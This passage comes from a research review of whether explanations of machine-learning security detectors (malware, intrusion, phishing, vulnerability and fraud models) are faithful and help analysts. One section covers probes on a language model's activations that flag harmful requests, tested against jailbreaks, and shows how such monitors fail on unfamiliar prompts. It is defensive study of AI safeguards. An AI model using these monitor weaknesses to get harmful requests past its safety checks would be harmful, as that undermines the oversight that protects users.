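|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 98.3% | 98.4% | 0.130 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.130 |
| DR-VGG | 88.8% | 90.4% | 0.103 | 0.187 | 0.073 | 0.108 |
| VulDeePecker | 91.8% | 92.0% | 0.395 | 0.475 | 0.345 | 0.360 |

The drop grew by between 3% and 82% for all six explanation methods on all three detectors, and accuracy rose slightly each time. But DAMD caught slightly less malware afterwards, with recall falling from 97.1% to 96.8%.

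FINER trains the detector on something very close to the test used to score it. A detector that has learned to call an item harmless once its important parts are gone will show a larger drop when a test removes them. That larger drop can still reflect a real improvement, because if the retrained detector depends more on the parts that the explanations identify, those explanations are more faithful to it. But the detector might simply have become more sensitive to any replacement, and a comparison with randomly chosen parts would show whether it had. The gains for LIME, which played no part in the training, suggest that the effect isn't confined to gradients. A test that FINER's training doesn't resemble, such as predicting the detector's verdicts on other real files, would be more convincing.

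He and colleagues compared the explanations with functions that security experts had marked as malicious in 13 files. For this test, FINER also combined several explanation methods. In at least 12 of the files, it matched the experts' labels better than integrated gradients did on the original DR-VGG. This result concerns plausibility and could help an analyst find the right code, but it isn't further evidence of faithfulness.

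### Training on the words that people highlight

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, set out to improve plausibility directly. Their training data included the words that human annotators had highlighted as the reason for each label. Besides learning to classify whole texts, the model learned to give the correct class a higher score when it saw only the highlighted words than when it saw random words from the same text. The total loss weighs the two aims against each other:

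$$\mathcal{L} = w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{highlights}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

For each classifier and dataset, the researchers trained models with many weights and looked for combinations of accuracy and plausibility where neither could improve without the other getting worse. These combinations form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and a developer can choose any point on it. The table shows how three chosen models differed from ones trained only to classify, with explanations from LIME. In every column, a positive number is an improvement.

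| Model and task | Accuracy (points) | Plausibility (points) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, hate speech | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Word-frequency model, hate speech | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| BERT-Mini, sentiment of tweets | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |

The word-frequency model shows a steep trade-off. It is the simplest of the three models, so it can't change which words it relies on very much without misclassifying more posts. Plausibility improved in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy rose in five and fell in four. The researchers picked these models by hand from results on the test data, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

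The effect on faithfulness was mixed. Sufficiency improved in seven of the nine cases and stayed the same in two, while comprehensiveness got worse in six. One would expect better sufficiency from a model trained to classify texts from a few words. The method reliably improves plausibility, but these results don't show that it makes explanations more faithful overall. The evidence that FINER improves faithfulness is stronger, though it comes mostly from the kind of test FINER trains for.

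Resck and colleagues defend the pursuit of plausibility by arguing that they change the model and leave the explanation method alone. An explainer trained to please its users could produce convincing but false explanations. If the classifier instead learns to rely on the words people consider relevant, a faithful explanation may also be convincing.

### Detectors that read a language model's activations

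The conflict between readable and accurate also arises for detectors that catch harmful requests to a language model. Such a detector can be very cheap if it reads the model's hidden states, which the model computes for every prompt anyway. A linear probe does this with a single weighted sum:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. Each product $w_i h_i$ is exactly the amount that one number in $h$ contributed to the probe's score, so the explanation is faithful to the probe. But $h$ contains thousands of unlabeled numbers, so an analyst can't interpret the explanation.

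A sparse autoencoder might fix this. It is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognizable theme, which another language model can describe in words. If a probe used only a handful of them, a person could explain why it flagged a prompt by naming the active features, such as those for weapons and secrecy. Researchers also hoped that such a probe would work better on unfamiliar prompts, since it would have fewer accidental patterns to learn.

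Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that hope in March 2025 on Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards) and on harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as repeating it in capitals. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5.

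The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features did very well on familiar data but clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The autoencoder also loses relevant information when it reconstructs the hidden state. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original.

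Readable features did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the comparison, so the autoencoder's features also helped improve the linear probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same on 113 classification tasks, few of them about safety. They imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding autoencoder probes changed which probe was chosen on 14 tasks and slightly lowered average performance. It didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Autoencoder probes did worse than plain logistic regression when labels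 were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

Their examples show how a readable feature can mislead. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English words rather than the idea. Another feature was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but it identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989. A probe that used this feature would have given its user a clear but false explanation.

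Anthropic researchers earlier reported that autoencoder features had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect this advantage came from using only one dataset and a weak baseline. In their own experiments, autoencoder probes that read every token of a prompt won on 19.6% of tasks against linear probes that read only the last token. Against a stronger baseline that could also read the whole prompt, the autoencoder probes won on 8.7%.

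Later work casts doubt on the near-perfect scores of probes in general. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a study in which holding out whole datasets lowered a similar score by 8 to 16 points.

Some of the disagreement with Google DeepMind's 0.999 may come from using different measures. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold for flagging them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. These results make linear probes look less reliable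 than they did in early 2025, but autoencoder features did even worse on unfamiliar data in both of the 2025 comparisons.

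## Does a faithful explanation show that a detector has learned the right thing?

No, a faithful explanation shows only what the detector relied on. That may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the test data but has no real connection to the threat.

Suppose a developer trains an email detector on phishing from many sources and on harmless mail from one company, which adds a legal disclaimer to every message. The detector can score almost perfectly by flagging any email without the disclaimer. A faithful explanation of its verdict on the IT Support email would be "no disclaimer", which an analyst would find absurd. An explanation that cited the mismatched sender and the link would look much better, but it would be false because the detector didn't use either of them.

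Any measure that scores explanations by their agreement with experts, such as the overlap with analysts' five key features in Kalakoti and colleagues' study, would give the false explanation a higher score. The developer would then lose the best evidence that the detector is broken.

### Extracting a readable copy of a detector

In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) looked for shortcuts in published network-traffic models. Their tool, Trustee, builds a decision tree that imitates a model. Unlike an attribution, which explains one verdict, the tree is meant to describe how the model reaches most of its verdicts.

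1. Trustee runs the model on its training data and records the outputs. The tree has to predict these outputs, not the correct labels.
2. It fits a tree to part of a random sample, for which the researchers suggest 30% of the data.
3. It finds items in the rest of the sample on which the tree and the model disagree, and adds extra copies of them to the data so that later trees get more practice on them.
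4. After 50 such rounds, it keeps the tree that agrees best with the model.
5. It prunes that tree to the few branches that classify the most items, usually about ten.
6. It repeats the whole process ten times and keeps the tree that agrees best with the other nine.

The last step guards against a misleading tree. In 50 runs without it, a few trees agreed with the others only about 80% of the time.

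For classifiers, Trustee measures fidelity as the F1 score of the decision tree's predictions, treating the model's predictions as correct. Fidelity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all seven models in the study. Pruning a tree can lower its fidelity, but unpruned trees may be too large to read, and one had 899 nodes.

An expert then has to read the tree and decide whether its rules make sense. A very small tree may mean that the detector learned a shortcut, or that the task is easy and never needed machine learning.

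### Shortcuts in published detectors

| Detector | What the tree relied on | F1 on the original kind of data | F1 in the follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN traffic | Bytes in the packet headers | 0.955 | 0.398, with the first 128 bytes altered |
| Heartbleed attacks | Size of the server's largest packet | 1.000 | 0.000, on 1,000 new attacks |
| Several kinds of attack | Bits of the time-to-live field | 0.999 | 0.282, on a campus network |

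The first detector was a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic (which passes through an encrypted tunnel) from other traffic, using the first 784 bytes of each recording. A decision tree that checked only three of those bytes reproduced all its classifications, yet none of the three has anything to do with VPNs. The ordinary recordings began with an Ethernet header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same position held different information in each class. For example, byte 49 gave the protocol in VPN recordings and was always 6 or 17, while in ordinary recordings it was part of a hardware address and usually a larger number.

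Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN recordings to values typical of ordinary traffic. The tree would have misclassified every recording, but the network's F1 score didn't change. The score fell only when they altered whole ranges of header bytes, because the network had also learned other shortcuts. A tree can therefore match a detector's verdicts perfectly and still describe only part of how the detector reaches them, as we would expect from Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations.

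The Heartbleed case is less obvious because an expert might well approve of a rule about unusually large replies, since Heartbleed tricks a server into sending back the contents of its memory. But the attacks in the dataset, CIC-IDS-2017, also kept their connections open between messages, which gave them unusual timing. The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool and packet sizes, but closed each connection once the server had leaked data. The detector missed all of them. The tree's rule about packet size should still have caught them, so the detector must have depended on something else as well, probably the timing.

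The third detector, nPrintML, used every bit of the headers of the first five packets in a flow (one exchange between two machines), 4,480 features in all. Its tree started with the time-to-live field, a number that the sender sets and each router lowers by one. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside. Most attacks came from a Linux machine that set the field to 64, and one type came from a Windows machine that set it to 128, so the detector had learned to recognize the attackers' computers.

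The detector caught none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows (attempts to overload a server) in 12 hours of traffic from a university campus. The researchers labelled this traffic with alerts from another intrusion detection system, so some labels may be wrong, but that could hardly explain a recall of zero. Removing the known shortcut did not fix the detector. The researchers kept deleting prominent features and retraining until only the optional part of one header remained, and F1 on the original dataset was still 0.990.

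The researchers chose models whose code and data were public, and they warn that their results don't show how common such faults are. One confirmed shortcut shows that a detector is unreliable, but an expert who finds none may have missed one, so Trustee can't show that a detector is reliable.

### The time-to-live value of 31

Time to live also differed between harmless flows and attacks in the intrusion data used to test XSEC, the prototype-based detector from the previous section. Most harmless flows had a minimum time to live of 31, while attacks usually had higher values. Shreekumar and colleagues show XSEC's explanations for two correct verdicts, one on a harmless flow with a value of 31 and one on an attack with a value of 254. XSEC ranked the feature third in both.

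They count this in XSEC's favour because LIME and SHAP ranked the feature between 8th and 31st when explaining another neural network's classifications of the same two flows. But those low ranks could be faithful, since equally accurate detectors can rely on different features.

Two of XSEC's errors follow the same pattern. It passed an attack where the feature had a value of 31 and flagged a harmless flow where the value was 254, and it ranked the feature third both times. These explanations are useful because they point to a possible cause of the errors.

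Where the traffic came from determines whether the pattern reflects attacks or the way the dataset was built. The data extend UNSW-NB15, a dataset created in 2015 by the Australian university UNSW. According to UNSW, a traffic generator called IXIA PerfectStorm produced a mixture of real normal activity and synthetic attacks. A dataset catalogue, FKIE-CAD's *UNSW-NB15*, lists the harmless traffic as synthetic too. Both sources describe the attacks as synthetic, so the attacks' time-to-live values depend on how someone configured the generator and the test network.

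*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) examined the raw traffic of seven intrusion datasets. It found that in one of them, UNSW-NB15, the protocol and time-to-live features alone separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy. Time to live seems to identify operating systems, and in at least one attack class the targets ran a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received harmless traffic.

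The values 31 and 254 fit this account. Each is one below a standard starting value (32 and 255), as would happen if packets from machines with different settings had crossed one router.

Flood and colleagues also changed the protocol, round-trip time and time-to-live values of attack flows to resemble those of harmless traffic. This fooled every model they tried, and they didn't need to know anything about the models' internals to do it.

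The pattern is therefore much more likely to come from the test network than from the attacks. Shreekumar and colleagues describe it as specific to this dataset. It is unknown how much of XSEC's accuracy depends on the pattern. Setting the attacks' minimum time to live to 31 and counting how many XSEC still catches would give a first estimate.

### Faithful explanations that miss the flaw

Vulnerability detectors make it possible to measure the difference between explaining the model and finding the threat, because the flawed lines of code are often known. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, tested ten explanation methods on seven such detectors. They measured faithfulness with deletion tests. They also measured coverage, the share of the relevant code that the explanation included:

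$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|s^e \cap s^v|}{|s^v|}$$

Here $s^e$ is the code that the explanation names and $s^v$ is the code in the relevant lines, which can be the lines that trigger the vulnerability or the lines that a fix changes. In one example, a program reserves space for 50 characters and later copies 99 characters out of it. The copying line triggers the fault, but the fix is to reserve more space.

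The table shows results for LIME on SySeVR, a neural network that reads code as a sequence of tokens. Each explanation lists seven tokens. SARD is a collection of test programs with known flaws, and the Fan dataset contains vulnerable functions from real projects.

| | SARD | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in score, LIME's tokens | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Average drop in score, random tokens | 0.13 | 0.01 |
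| Coverage of the fixing lines, LIME's tokens | 21% | 3% |
| Coverage of the fixing lines, random tokens | 15% | 3% |
| Highest possible coverage with seven tokens | 86% | 28% |

On SARD, LIME clearly found tokens that the detector relied on, since altering them removed most of the detector's score. But those tokens covered little more of the fixing lines than random tokens did. When GNNExplainer was used to explain another detector, IVDetect, faithfulness on SARD ranged from 74% to 92%, while coverage ranged from 7% to 64% for triggering lines and from 18% to 66% for fixing lines. Some of the lowest coverage values were probably unavoidable, because an explanation that contains only one statement can't cover several lines.

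Low coverage of triggering lines may not be a fault. The copying line in the example also appears in the repaired program, so a detector can't use it to tell the two versions apart. Poor coverage of the fixing lines is harder to excuse, because the versions differ in those lines.

Cheng and colleagues blame both the explanation methods and irrelevant features that the detectors had learned. They repaired some of the vulnerable functions by hand, differently from the dataset's repairs. The detectors still flagged a significant share of these repaired functions as vulnerable, but raised fewer false alarms on the dataset's own repaired versions. They had apparently learned what repaired code in the dataset usually looks like rather than what makes code vulnerable. Most of the detectors had F1 scores above 90% on SARD, but all did much worse on the real projects. The researchers attribute that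 drop to the greater complexity of real code, and some of the Fan labels are also wrong.

If a detector ignores the flawed line, a faithful explanation of its prediction may lead a developer to look for the bug in the wrong place. An explanation method that always highlighted the flawed line would help the developer more, but it would misrepresent how the detector made its prediction.

### Explanations as input to a detector

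An explanation can also describe the code accurately without accurately explaining the detector's verdict. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VulnLens, a detector that takes explanations as input. GPT-5.4 first describes seven aspects of a function, such as memory access and object lifetime, and is instructed not to judge whether the function is vulnerable. A separately trained network then uses the code and the descriptions to predict whether it is.

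VulnLens was 75.5% accurate on 526 functions, and its F1 score was 7.3 percentage points higher than that of a detector trained on the code alone. On average, two reviewers rated 98.6% of the descriptions they checked as fully correct. The descriptions therefore helped even though a few were flawed.

The descriptions were nearly always right, but about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. If a description notes a missing bounds check and VulnLens flags the function, the missing check may not be the reason. The gain in F1 shows that the descriptions influenced verdicts overall, but not which statement mattered for a particular function. The descriptions could also introduce a shortcut, because GPT-5.4 saw details other than the label, such as the project and file names.

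### Accuracy leads on other data

Shortcuts don't necessarily make explanations less faithful. A detector that relied only on time-to-live values would be very easy to explain. But shortcuts can make accuracy and faithfulness appear to trade off when a study scores explanations by how well they agree with experts. In such a study, the detector that exploits a shortcut best gets both the highest accuracy and the lowest explanation score.

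The accuracy lead may not be real either. Flood and colleagues repeated a published experiment on UNSW-NB15 in which a complex method learned to detect a type of attack from 100 examples. It was 88.0% accurate, compared with 82% for a simpler network. They then removed flows that appeared in several attack classes, along with features, including time to live, that separated the classes suspiciously well. The lead shrank from 6 points to 1.5. Training the simpler network for longer put it ahead, at 84.4% against 83.5%.

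An easy test can also hide a complex detector's advantage over a simple one. Flood and colleagues matched the 99.7% accuracy of LUCID, a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks, with a random forest that used three features instead of 100. All the attacks in the data had targeted the same web page, so the server's replies were almost identical in size. This dataset therefore doesn't require a complex detector, but the result doesn't show that a simple one would do as well on varied attacks. The same doubt applies when readable detectors match opaque ones on easy datasets. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues separated attacks from normal traffic in ten intrusion datasets with 70% to 100% accuracy using only the destination port, the number that identifies the service a connection is for.

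Email collections carry the same risk, since the phishing study's two sources differ in age and style. Detectors should therefore be compared on data from another source or a later period. The gap between two detectors matters more than whether both get worse, because the new data may be harder. Without retraining, VulnLens fell to 66.4% accuracy on a second collection, SecVulEval. But its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, a language model that gave its own verdicts, grew from 4.2 points to 7.6, so the lead wasn't peculiar to the first dataset. Trad and colleagues didn't test on either collection whether VulnLens's explanations of its own verdicts, as opposed to its descriptions of the code, were faithful.

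## Do explanations help the people who act on alerts?

In the experiments with professional fraud analysts, explanations mostly made the analysts more confident but not measurably more accurate. Studies of security staff are somewhat more favourable, but few compare having explanations with having none.

Large organizations often run a security operations centre, where alerts from detectors arrive in a queue. In the usual routine, as described in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), junior analysts dismiss false alarms and escalate the remaining alerts to more experienced colleagues, who investigate. If the threat is real, the team contains it, for example by blocking a sender or isolating a machine. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per centre, of which analysts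 ignore 62%.

An explanation could save an analyst time by pointing to the right evidence. It could also improve the decision, especially if it exposes a mistake. In the earlier payslip example, an analyst who knows the payroll company's mailing service could read the explanation "mismatched sender plus link" and release the email at once.

Researchers seldom check whether explanations help the people who act on alerts. Nadeem and colleagues found that 58% of the security work they reviewed aimed to assist users, but that researchers ran user studies in only 14% of cases.

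### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on three professional analysts who reviewed real orders from a large online retailer. The retailer's random forest gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system normally approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617, so the analysts mostly see the uncertain cases in between. They can approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

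The experiment had seven conditions with 500 orders each. The analysts first saw only the order data, then the data with the fraud score. The other five conditions added a list of features, coloured to show whether each one pointed towards fraud. Three of the lists came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based models) and TreeInterpreter, another method for such models. The other two lists were controls, one of randomly chosen features and one of irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

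The main measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost. With the study's chosen costs, it works out as

$$\text{loss} = \frac{0.8\,B + 3\,M}{4\,L}$$

$B$ is the value of legitimate orders that the analysts declined, $M$ is the value of fraudulent orders they approved, and $L$ is the value of all legitimate orders. A legitimate order counts for four times its value because the researchers expect the customer to spend another three times that amount in future. Declining it brings a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future spending, so the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value.

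| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Recall | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
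| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, and they escalated less than half as many orders. Lost revenue hardly changed, because they wrongly declined fewer orders but missed about as much fraud, and missed fraud costs more than wrongly declined orders.

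None of the three explanation methods significantly improved revenue, accuracy or escalations compared with showing analysts the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Yet the share of decisions analysts said they were sure of was over 10 percentage points higher with these explanations.

Recall was lower in all five conditions with explanations. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders, so a drop from 49% to 39% means analysts missed about eight more, which could be chance. The analysts also saw the conditions one after another and approved about 86% of orders in the last two, compared with 81% when they had only the data and score. They may have become more lenient over time.

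### Why did an earlier experiment find a benefit?

In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested the same three methods with the same retailer and three analysts, and credited the explanations with a significant gain in accuracy. They resampled the orders so that half were fraudulent, whereas the real share among reviewed orders is about 15%. Their analysts couldn't escalate orders, and their accuracy measure treated every error as equally costly. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three of these features and used more orders per condition. They attribute their different result to this more realistic design.

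The new cost measure can't be the whole reason, since explanations didn't improve plain accuracy in 2024 either. The class balance can't account for it by arithmetic alone. If half of the 2024 orders had been fraudulent and the analysts' error rates had stayed the same, accuracy would still have been higher with the score alone (about 69%) than with any of the three explanation methods (64% to 65%).

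But analysts may behave differently when half the orders are fraudulent. Chance, practice from the first experiment or the option to escalate could also have contributed, and the two studies can't separate these causes. The 2024 result is the better guide to this retailer's daily work because the test conditions were closer to the real job, but it comes from only three people at one company.

### An audit of eight kinds of Shapley value

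*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering payment fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw a model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They then labelled each case "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

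The researchers kept the display fixed and varied what the Shapley calculation substitutes for an absent feature. The zero baseline substitutes zero. The joint-marginal version draws each missing value at random from that feature's usual range, and the conditional version draws values that fit the features still present. The filtered conditional version uses only cases whose scores fall in a chosen range. The control condition showed no explanation.

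The table shows four of the eight versions. An odds ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of the outcome were 50% higher than in the comparison. Accuracy and confidence are compared with results when no explanation was given, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| Version | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Accuracy, odds ratio | Confidence, odds ratio | Clarity, odds ratio |
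|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are rough. For the joint-marginal version, which had the highest accuracy, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the published standard error is about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Three versions, including the conditional one, raised the odds of higher confidence by 49% to 58%.

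Faithfulness scores didn't predict which explanations people found clear. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test and the filtered conditional version did best on the insertion test, but participants found both confusing. In an analysis of individual cases, better scores on the standard metrics weren't associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

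Clarity and confidence are poor measures of usefulness, though. An explanation that reveals a bad reason for a score should make an analyst less confident in that score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues didn't test whether more faithful explanations led to more accurate decisions. The correlation between the deletion area and the accuracy odds ratio is −0.04 across their averages for the eight versions, but with only eight rough estimates, a relationship is still possible.

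### What security staff say they want

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners. Most considered correct classification a key factor in whether to adopt a tool, and false alarms were a major complaint. They thought highlighted features could help check a model, but they also wanted help, such as links to earlier events, with understanding the attack and deciding what to do next. Some worried that explanations would overload or mislead analysts.

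Rastogi and colleagues found similar requests in a survey of 248 people who work in security operations and interviews with 24. During triage, analysts wanted a short reason, such as a known malicious domain, and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores. One interviewee wanted to know which logs or past incidents a confidence figure was based on.

A list of past incidents involving the same domain would meet these requests and help an analyst judge the threat, even if the detector never used that information.

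### Explanations in security operations

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports a live trial at Sandia National Laboratories that added TreeSHAP explanations to a malware detector 11 analysts already used. The analysts seldom used the explanations, and their decisions didn't become more accurate. The detector's verdict appeared in the system where they handled incidents, but the explanations were in a separate tool.

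Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, reports more encouraging results from a simulation with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation:

| Style of explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Changed their first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 12% |
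| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 18% |
| "What if" statements, some with sliders | 78% | 21.2 | 19% |
| Confidence display with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 | 23% |

The style of explanation clearly mattered in this experiment, but every condition included an explanation. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If they usually were, participants could have improved by following them more often, without understanding them any better. The figures on changed judgments don't settle this, because they combine changes for the better with changes for the worse.

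For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues built a language-model assistant that looks up evidence about an alert and drafts a report with a verdict. Over about three months, six experienced analysts at a university used it in their real work, on 108 alerts they chose. They reused at least part of its text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67%.

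At first, the analysts distrusted the assistant's written summaries of database lookups, even when they were correct. The researchers then added screenshots of the source pages, and use increased. Only three of the 108 alerts predate the change, so its effect on how much text the analysts reused is uncertain. The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time, though they compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes manually.

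A screenshot lets an analyst check a fact about the threat, but it doesn't show that the fact influenced the assistant's verdict or make the explanation more faithful.

### Do explanations make people accept wrong verdicts?

Over-reliance means accepting a verdict that the available evidence should have led the analyst to reject. An explanation can make this more common even while overall accuracy improves. Suppose a detector gives 100 verdicts, of which 90 are right, and an explanation makes analysts more willing to accept all of them:

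| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
| With explanations | 81 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 83 |

The analysts make five more correct decisions but catch four fewer of the detector's mistakes. A study can detect this only if it reports decisions on right and wrong verdicts separately, with and without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, and Rajhans don't report decisions this way.

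Explanations may still lead people to rely too much on a model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard higher confidence without higher accuracy as a warning sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Their participants were also much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth, which could mean that they followed its errors or that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study would accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and supported by evidence. Rajhans found that novices tended to trust the written reasons too much.

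An explanation's tone may also matter. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports that people in a simulated operations centre accepted recommendations more often when the wording was assertive, and that people who met errors early kept overriding the system even after it improved. This is weak evidence, because the paper gives neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests for the experiment.

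Other results suggest that experienced analysts don't automatically accept explanations. In the fraud experiment, even irrelevant explanations didn't significantly change the revenue lost. In Banstola and colleagues' study, analysts closed seven alerts as benign that the assistant called malicious. The assistant was clearly wrong about one of them, because it had treated malware mentioned in the alert's reference material as if it were on the user's computer.

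The analysts in that study were less sceptical than the 67% agreement suggests. In 26 of the 36 disagreements, the assistant had labelled an alert uncertain and the analyst closed it as benign. When the assistant labelled an alert "benign" or "malicious", the analysts agreed in 60 of 68 cases (88%). Nobody independently checked how many of those 60 verdicts were right.

### Can people recognize an unfaithful explanation?

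Analysts can recognize some explanations that make no sense. In the fraud experiment, they rated the available information much lower when the explanation listed random or irrelevant features than when they had no explanation, although the data and score were the same. But these explanations were implausible as well as unfaithful, so the ratings don't show whether analysts would notice an unfaithful explanation that was plausible.

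A false explanation is harder to spot when it is plausible. For example, an analyst can't tell from reading the IT Support email that its urgent wording hardly affected the score, but could find out by removing the wording and running the detector again. The sliders in Rajhans's simulation offered a similar check, provided they showed how the system really responded.

Two of the studies varied faithfulness to some extent, but neither isolated it. Amarasinghe and colleagues' random and irrelevant explanations were also less plausible than the others. The versions in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' audit differed in deletion and insertion scores, but also in clarity and in the comparison they made, since each used a different stand-in for absent features.

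The effect of faithfulness itself on analysts' decisions is therefore unmeasured. A direct test would give analysts a set of alerts that includes known detector errors, with equally convincing explanations, some faithful and some not. It would then compare how many errors the analysts caught with each kind of explanation.

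## What should an operator require before deploying a detector?

An operator should first establish how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the more explainable detector. In the phishing test by Shreekumar and colleagues, XSEC wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate websites, while the best ordinary network wrongly flagged 3.1%. If an organization's staff opened a million legitimate pages a day, those rates would mean 71,000 and 31,000 daily false alarms.

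Reviewing the extra 40,000 alerts by hand, at one minute each, would occupy 83 analysts for an eight-hour shift every day. Even 31,000 alerts a day is about eight times the average that Rastogi and colleagues cite for a security operations centre. If the staff also opened 10,000 phishing pages a day, XSEC would catch 9,480 of them and the other network 9,600. About 12% of XSEC's alerts would be real, compared with 24% of the other network's.

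These estimates are rough because both false positive rates come from about 1,000 legitimate sites. The 95% confidence intervals are 57,000 to 89,000 false alarms for XSEC and 22,000 to 44,000 for the other network, and they hold only if the organization's pages resemble the test sites. The difference in false alarms also varies with the detector and the data. XSEC with 20 prototypes per class would raise 56,000 false alarms, though its explanations were less faithful. On one of the phishing datasets that Fajar and colleagues tried, the readable model raised fewer false alarms than the opaque one.

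### What can an unfaithful explanation cost?

An operator can easily count false alarms, but the damage from a false explanation is harder to estimate because it depends on what people do with the explanation.

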